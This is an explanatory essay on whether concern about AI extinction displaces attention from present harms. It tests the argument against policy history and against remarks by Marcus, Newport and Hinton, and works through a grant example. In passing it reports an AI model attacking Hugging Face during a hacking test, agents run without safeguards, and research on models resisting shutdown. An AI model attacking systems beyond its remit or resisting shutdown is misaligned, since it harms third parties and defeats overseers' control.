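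In March, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez wanted to halt data centres until the government could guarantee that AI would be safe, that workers would share in its gains and that electricity prices wouldn't rise (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). By September, Sanders's new bill was about superintelligence alone. Warnings about extinction grew much louder between the two bills, but the change is weak evidence that they crowded out his other concerns, because the second bill doesn't replace the first and a senator can sponsor both. It would be better evidence if Sanders stopped campaigning on jobs.

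### Did extinction displace present harms?

The American record up to 2025 is evidence against the claim that fear of extinction pushes present harms off government agendas. If the claim were true, governments should pay less attention to present harms when that fear is strongest and more when it fades, but nearly the opposite happened. The executive order of October 2023 covered both kinds of risk in detail, when extinction was a prominent concern. The American and British governments dropped bias from their agendas in early 2025, when both were trying to talk less about safety of any kind.

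Late 2026 fits the hypothesis better, because extinction returned to government agendas but bias did not. In the United States, though, the Trump administration had already removed bias from its agenda, so the accord could hardly have displaced it. Britain is harder to judge, because Burnham could easily have added a fifth principle on discrimination and his office gave no reason for leaving it out. To show that the focus on extinction was the reason, a critic would need evidence such as an earlier draft that included discrimination or an official's account of why it was removed.

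A document about superintelligence that doesn't mention bias is little evidence by itself that one concern has displaced the other. Most laws deal with one problem at a time. California's law on companion chatbots has no section on engineered pandemics, but that doesn't show that concern about lonely teenagers has displaced concern about biological weapons. The better test is whether legislators also address other problems, as California's did in 2025.

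The Bletchley Park summit remains the best example for people who make the distraction argument. Even there, the organisers moved discussion of present harms to other meetings, some of which produced results. The summit may have set back people harmed by AI in a less visible way. Ministers and senior officials spent months preparing for it, and some of that time might otherwise have gone into domestic rules on automated decisions. No public record shows how they would have spent it.

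### Did a third priority displace both?

The other hypothesis is that competitiveness and national security displaced both extinction risk and present harms from government agendas. It has much better support, but competitiveness had different effects from national security.

Competitiveness did weaken rules on both. Trump's repeal is the clearest case, because his administration dropped requirements on safety testing and civil rights and named dominance in AI as the goal. Its July 2025 action plan described winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. In the week before the accord, Trump was still talking this way at the United Nations, where he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’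 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

The focus on national security had a more selective effect, and often kept catastrophic risks on the agenda. The same action plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on AI risk, but also for research on controlling AI and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. Britain's institute also dropped bias from its agenda but kept loss of control. Advocates of AI safety could therefore present their concerns to a security ministry in a way that advocates of fairness could not.

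But governments also cite national security as a reason to use AI more, so appeals to it don't reliably support AI safety. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on a June 2026 directive, the White House celebrated agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. Those agreements would do little to reassure someone who fears losing control of AI.

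Elections complicate the comparison. Governments changed in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025, and new governments usually drop some of their predecessors' projects. Many Republicans also considered Biden's rules on bias ideological and would have removed them even if China had no AI industry. The loss of those rules is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than the loss of safety reporting, which was a less partisan issue.

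It is also hard to tell whether the competitiveness argument changed anyone's mind. Vance gave his speech three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, so he was explaining an existing policy. The accord suggests that such arguments have limits, because a run of alarming incidents led the same administration to take up safety again within two years. But its commitments were voluntary, and Trump made clear that the companies should police themselves while they continued to build.

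## How do you evaluate a particular displacement argument, step by step?

People hear or read most displacement arguments as a single remark or a headline, without the grant records or draft bills that would help to check them. Seven questions partly make up for this missing evidence by showing what the speaker would have to establish. They work the same way whichever risk the speaker favours.

1. *What are the two risks, and what decision is at stake?* The answer should describe each risk precisely and name someone who has to choose. "Extinction by 2030" is precise, but "AI" could mean anything from bail software to superintelligence. A call to worry less isn't yet a decision, and neither is a call to worry more. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's resignation post didn't tell people what they were supposed to do about the danger.
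2. *Which of the five arguments is it?* It may be denial, priority, crowding out, sufficiency or motive. To answer, write the conclusion as one sentence and add the missing premise. If a text contains several arguments, test each separately.
3. *What do the two risks share, and who controls it?* Look for a budget, a bill, a meeting or a page, and for the person who can reassign it. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* has two good examples: the hours of a lawyer who is drafting a bill, and a politician's time. "Public attention" is a weaker answer because nobody allocates it. Someone who simply denies a risk, or attacks the motives of those who raise it, doesn't need a shared resource.
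4. *What shows that the resource moves from one risk to the other?* It isn't enough that one risk got the lawyer's time. The client must also have been willing to pay for work on the other. A rejected application or an item struck from an agenda would be good evidence.
5. *Which risk ranks higher, and by what measure?* The answer needs a unit, a period and a probability. If the decision is about money, it also needs an estimate of what the next dollar would achieve.
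6. *Would one measure help with both risks?* Name the measure, and check whether adopting it for one risk would make the other worse.
7. *Does the argument work in reverse?* Swap the two risks and keep the reasoning. If the reversed argument is just as convincing, the original gives no reason to favour either risk. If it is less convincing, the speaker should be able to name the difference and apply it consistently.

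For the ranking, Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, suggests a formula that splits expected harm into three parts:

*risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability*

The hazard is the probability of the dangerous event, the exposure is the value of what it could reach, and the vulnerability is the share of that value that would be lost. If a flood has a 10 percent chance of reaching a street of 100 houses and would ruin half of them, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × 0.5, or five houses. Two people can therefore agree that superintelligence is coming and still disagree about the risk, if only one of them thinks humanity would survive it.

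### Marcus and Newport on the end of the world

Two days after Coxon's post, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, published *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He told the worried television presenter, and everyone else, not to fear that humanity might be gone within five years. He writes in the subtitle that AI already causes harm, and that "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies has made the situation worse".

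*The risks and the decision.* The dismissed risk is extinction by 2030, which is much narrower than extinction by AI at any date. Marcus presumes that superintelligence will arrive eventually, and he has written elsewhere that society should work much harder on AI safety even if it has 10 or 20 years. The favoured risk combines the harms AI does now with the growing power of OpenAI and Anthropic. In the article, Marcus mostly asks people to stop worrying, but he has also proposed specific decisions. He called for a boycott of the two companies' consumer products, and in October he argued that self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

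*The type of argument.* Marcus denies that AI will kill everyone by 2030. He also makes an argument related to crowding out that goes further, claiming that the warnings make the favoured risk larger. Whenever "doomers" raise the alarm, he writes, venture capitalists "toss in billions more", which makes the companies richer and more powerful. His earlier essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* contains the ordinary crowding-out argument, that cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography get too little notice because "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention".

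*The shared resource.* Extinction and deepfakes compete for space that editors and producers control, and Coxon took up much of it. Earlier resignation posts had far fewer views. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, had about a million, according to Fortune (2026). The claim about venture capital is different because investors choose between AI companies and other investments and don't divide a budget between two risks.

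*The evidence.* Marcus gives no figures to show that warnings attract investment. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that they do, and pointed out that some work on existential risk, such as research on AI-designed biological weapons, doesn't describe an all-powerful machine. The three resignation posts suggest a rough test. If Marcus is right, AI companies should have found it easier to raise money after Coxon's post than after Sharma's. But investors negotiate for months before they commit, so their memos would be better evidence.

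Marcus's argument has more historical support, because fear of dangerous AI helped to justify founding OpenAI. But keeping quiet about that danger now wouldn't necessarily make the company smaller. The experiments and polls don't show that talk of extinction has reduced concern about present harms, though nobody seems to have counted the news stories about each.

Marcus's own response to Coxon also counts against him, because it shows that he got useful evidence about the risk he emphasises from a warning about extinction. He liked Coxon's post because it revealed how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and he agreed with its charge of hubris. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another post in which he called Coxon's account "disconcerting (and plausible)", though exaggerated on timing.

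*The ranking.* Denying a risk requires a reason to think its probability is low. Marcus's main reason is about human vulnerability, since even a hostile superintelligence would have to find a way to kill everyone, and he has never seen a convincing explanation of how it would. He finds the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book weak. This is a good reason to lower an estimate for 2030, but not to put the chance at zero, because people can expect to lose without knowing how, as a beginner can against a chess champion.

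He adds that AI safety campaigners have raised perhaps a billion dollars without demonstrating a working solution to the core problem. That matters to a funder deciding where to give next, but the lack of success so far could mean either that the work is hopeless or that it needs more money.

*Shared remedies.* In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, published a day earlier about the same news, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames a narrow class of systems, namely agents that companies equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. He wants the companies to stop racing to build them, which people who fear a takeover would presumably welcome too. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development but not the later statement on extinction, according to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction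 threat 'overblown'* (2023). So he has already supported a remedy alongside people whose main fear he doesn't share.

The reversal step applies Marcus's objection to his own claims. He faults others for predicting a disaster without working out the steps. But in an earlier essay he suggests that exaggerated claims about AI led governments to use unreliable systems in war, which may accidentally speed up a war and perhaps cause thousands or millions of deaths. That prediction needs its steps worked out too, although it at least starts from systems already in use. His claim about investors lacks that advantage, and records could confirm or refute it. If alarm sells AI, his warnings about AI hacking should sell it too, because they also make the product sound powerful. Marcus would have to explain why they don't.

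These questions don't undermine his doubts about 2030 or his case for regulating the companies, which doesn't depend on whether extinction is likely. His claim that the warnings have made matters worse is unproven. Investors' memos could support part of it, and so could a broadcaster's records showing that items on extinction had replaced items on fraud. A detailed account of how AI could kill everyone, with steps that experts in biology or warfare found plausible, would weaken his denial of the extinction risk.

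Newport makes a better causal claim in his follow-up essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. On his account, OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face because the company was desperate to do well on a hacking test that it considered a milestone towards superintelligence. Internal messages or testimony could settle whether this is true. Newport relies on conversations with people connected to the companies, and he allows that OpenAI may also have wanted a good score before selling shares. But if he is right, the companies' race is to blame, and members of the public who worry about extinction haven't contributed to it.

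Newport's denial is weaker than Marcus's because it depends on superintelligence being "many, many key technical innovations away", and he doesn't say which ones. One reader replied that in early 2026 the leading models scored no more than 2 percent on a hard reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, and that by September they had solved it. If Newport listed the missing innovations, people could check his claim as new models appear.

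### Hinton on Gebru's concerns

Hinton made his best-known remark about present harms in May 2023, just after he left Google. A CNN interviewer asked him about Timnit Gebru, who had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says it fired her. According to West Hawaii Today (2023), Hinton replied that her and her colleagues' concerns were "rather different" from his and not "as existentially serious" as machines outsmarting people and taking over.

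The dismissed risk is the harm described in Gebru's paper, such as bias, and the favoured risk is takeover. The decision at issue is whether Hinton, as a senior researcher, should have supported his colleague Gebru in 2020. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), the interviewer was asking about his silence when she lost her job. Fortune (2023) reported that Margaret Mitchell, who had helped to lead Google's AI ethics work, was upset that he hadn't used his position to speak out.

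Taken literally, Hinton's remark is only the first premise of a priority argument. It would excuse his silence only if supporting Gebru's cause had competed with work on takeover for some resource, and it doesn't seem to have. A public statement would have taken very little of his time. It could hardly have taken anything from his campaign against takeover, because he hadn't started one. He told CNN that he had "suddenly realized" that these systems were getting smarter than people. When Rolling Stone asked about his silence, he gave a different reason, unrelated to takeover, which was that colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

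The ranking depends on what "existentially" means. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker called it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms aren't existential. She pointed out that these harms fall most heavily on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs. She was thinking of the lives of particular people, while Hinton was thinking of the survival of the species, so each could be right by their own measure. Hinton's measure puts takeover first in severity. But his answer gave no probability, and it didn't address whether another researcher or dollar would do more good against takeover than against bias.

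The dismissal is weakest when we ask whether the two risks share remedies. Gebru and her co-authors had advised companies to weigh environmental and financial costs first, and to document their data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web. They also encouraged research in directions other than ever larger models. If the companies had followed that last piece of advice in 2021, they might well have taken longer to build the systems that alarmed Hinton two years later. In West Hawaii Today, Mohammad Hosseini, a researcher at Northwestern University, contrasted these specific proposals with Hinton's admission that it wasn't clear anyone could solve the problem of control.

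Whittaker's reply nearly reverses Hinton's argument. She said that talk of takeover distracts people from the handful of corporations that control AI. Ranking risks by potential severity puts takeover first, while ranking them by certainty puts Gebru's concerns first. Neither speaker explained why their standard was the right one. Whittaker also argued that there is no evidence that AI models are conscious, but a machine wouldn't need to be conscious to be dangerous.

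Other people have offered better reasons for putting extinction first. The forum post on distraction lists several common replies, and the strongest is that laws already cover many present harms while few deal with extinction. This is a claim about neglect, which affects how much a legislator would achieve by spending another hour on each problem. Someone could answer it by showing that nobody enforces the existing laws.

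Hinton's claim that takeover would be the worse outcome still stands, but it doesn't show that Gebru's concerns deserved less support. He has since made clear that he doesn't think they did, telling Rolling Stone that takeover was the more serious threat but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently". In another interview that May, with PBS, he began his list of AI's risks with fake news, polarisation and lost jobs. The original remark should be judged differently if supporting Gebru had meant giving up work on takeover, or if her recommendations would have made takeover more likely, for example by handing the lead to a more careless company.

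### A foundation with $10 million

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on reducing AI risks this year, and two applicants each need all of it. One is a laboratory that tests whether advanced models resist being shut down. The other is a team that repairs hospital software that fails to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A programme officer tells the board to fund the hospital team instead of the laboratory.

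This is a priority argument, and the risks and the decision are clear. The board controls the shared resource. Neither project can start with less than $10 million, so if the board funds one, it must refuse the other.

The ranking seems to go against the officer. The board thinks that there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people, and that the laboratory would remove one ten-thousandth of that risk. The laboratory would therefore save an expected 8 billion × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 8,000 lives, while the hospital team would save 1,000.

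But a larger donor has signed an agreement to pay for the laboratory if the foundation doesn't. If the foundation does pay, the donor will instead give its $10 million to the next project on its list. That project also concerns shutdown, but the donor's reviewers consider it a fiftieth as useful as the laboratory, so it would save 160 lives in expectation.

| The foundation funds | The larger donor funds | Expected lives saved |
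|---|---|---|
| The laboratory | The next project on its list | 8,000 + 160 = 8,160 |
| The hospital team | The laboratory | 1,000 + 8,000 = 9,000 |

The officer is right by a margin of 840 lives, even though the laboratory is worth eight times as much as the hospital team. The laboratory will open either way, so the foundation is effectively choosing between the hospital team and the donor's next project.

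The board still has to ask whether one project could serve both purposes. It couldn't, because the laboratory has no patient records and the hospital team has no access to advanced models. The officer's reasoning also works in reverse, since the officer agrees that the foundation should fund the laboratory if the donor had promised to fund the hospital team instead. The figure of 1,000 lives has better evidence than the other two figures, because it comes from a trial in several hospitals and they are expert guesses. The board should therefore check how wrong the guesses would have to be to change its decision.

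The decision would change if the donor's next project were more than an eighth as useful as the laboratory. It would also change if the chance of catastrophe were above 6.25 percent, because the next project would then save more than 1,000 lives. If there were more than about an 11 percent chance that the donor would break the agreement and spend the money on neither risk, the foundation should fund the laboratory itself.

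The officer's conclusion applies only to this grant. It doesn't imply that loss of control is unreal, or that the public should worry about it less. The conclusion depends on the larger donor continuing to take that risk seriously.

### How to restate an argument that has failed

A failed displacement argument often contains a good point that doesn't need the dismissal. If the two risks don't compete for the same resource, the simplest repair is to drop the comparison. For example, Marcus could argue that Congress should regulate OpenAI and Anthropic because they are too careless and too powerful to regulate themselves, and someone who expects extinction by 2030 could fully agree.

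One can also rank two risks without dismissing either. A few days after the CNN interview, Hinton said that AI might turn out to be more urgent than climate change, but that he "wouldn't like to devalue climate change", which he also called a huge risk (Fortune, 2023). Similarly, Marcus wrote that month in *AI risks, short-term and long* that he and Hinton still disagreed about technical details but now agreed that AI posed serious risks in both the short and the long term.

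If the speaker does want to move something from one risk to another, the restated argument should name it. The examples below are invented.

| Failed version | Restated version |
|---|---|
| Talk of extinction distracts from fraud | This programme ran eight items on extinction last month and none on fraud, so the next one should be about fraud |
| Bias is trivial compared with extinction | Another donor will pay for the bias audit if we don't, so our grant should go to research on control |
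| Extinction is a fantasy | The chance of extinction by 2030 is below 1 in 10,000, for these reasons, so a plan that ends in 2030 can leave it out |
| Strict rules on today's AI would prevent a takeover anyway | These three rules would block most of the known routes to a takeover, and work on the remaining routes would cost more than it is worth |

The restated versions can still be wrong. The first is wrong if the programme's records show that it ran four items on fraud last month. The third is wrong if a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is still too high for the planners to ignore.
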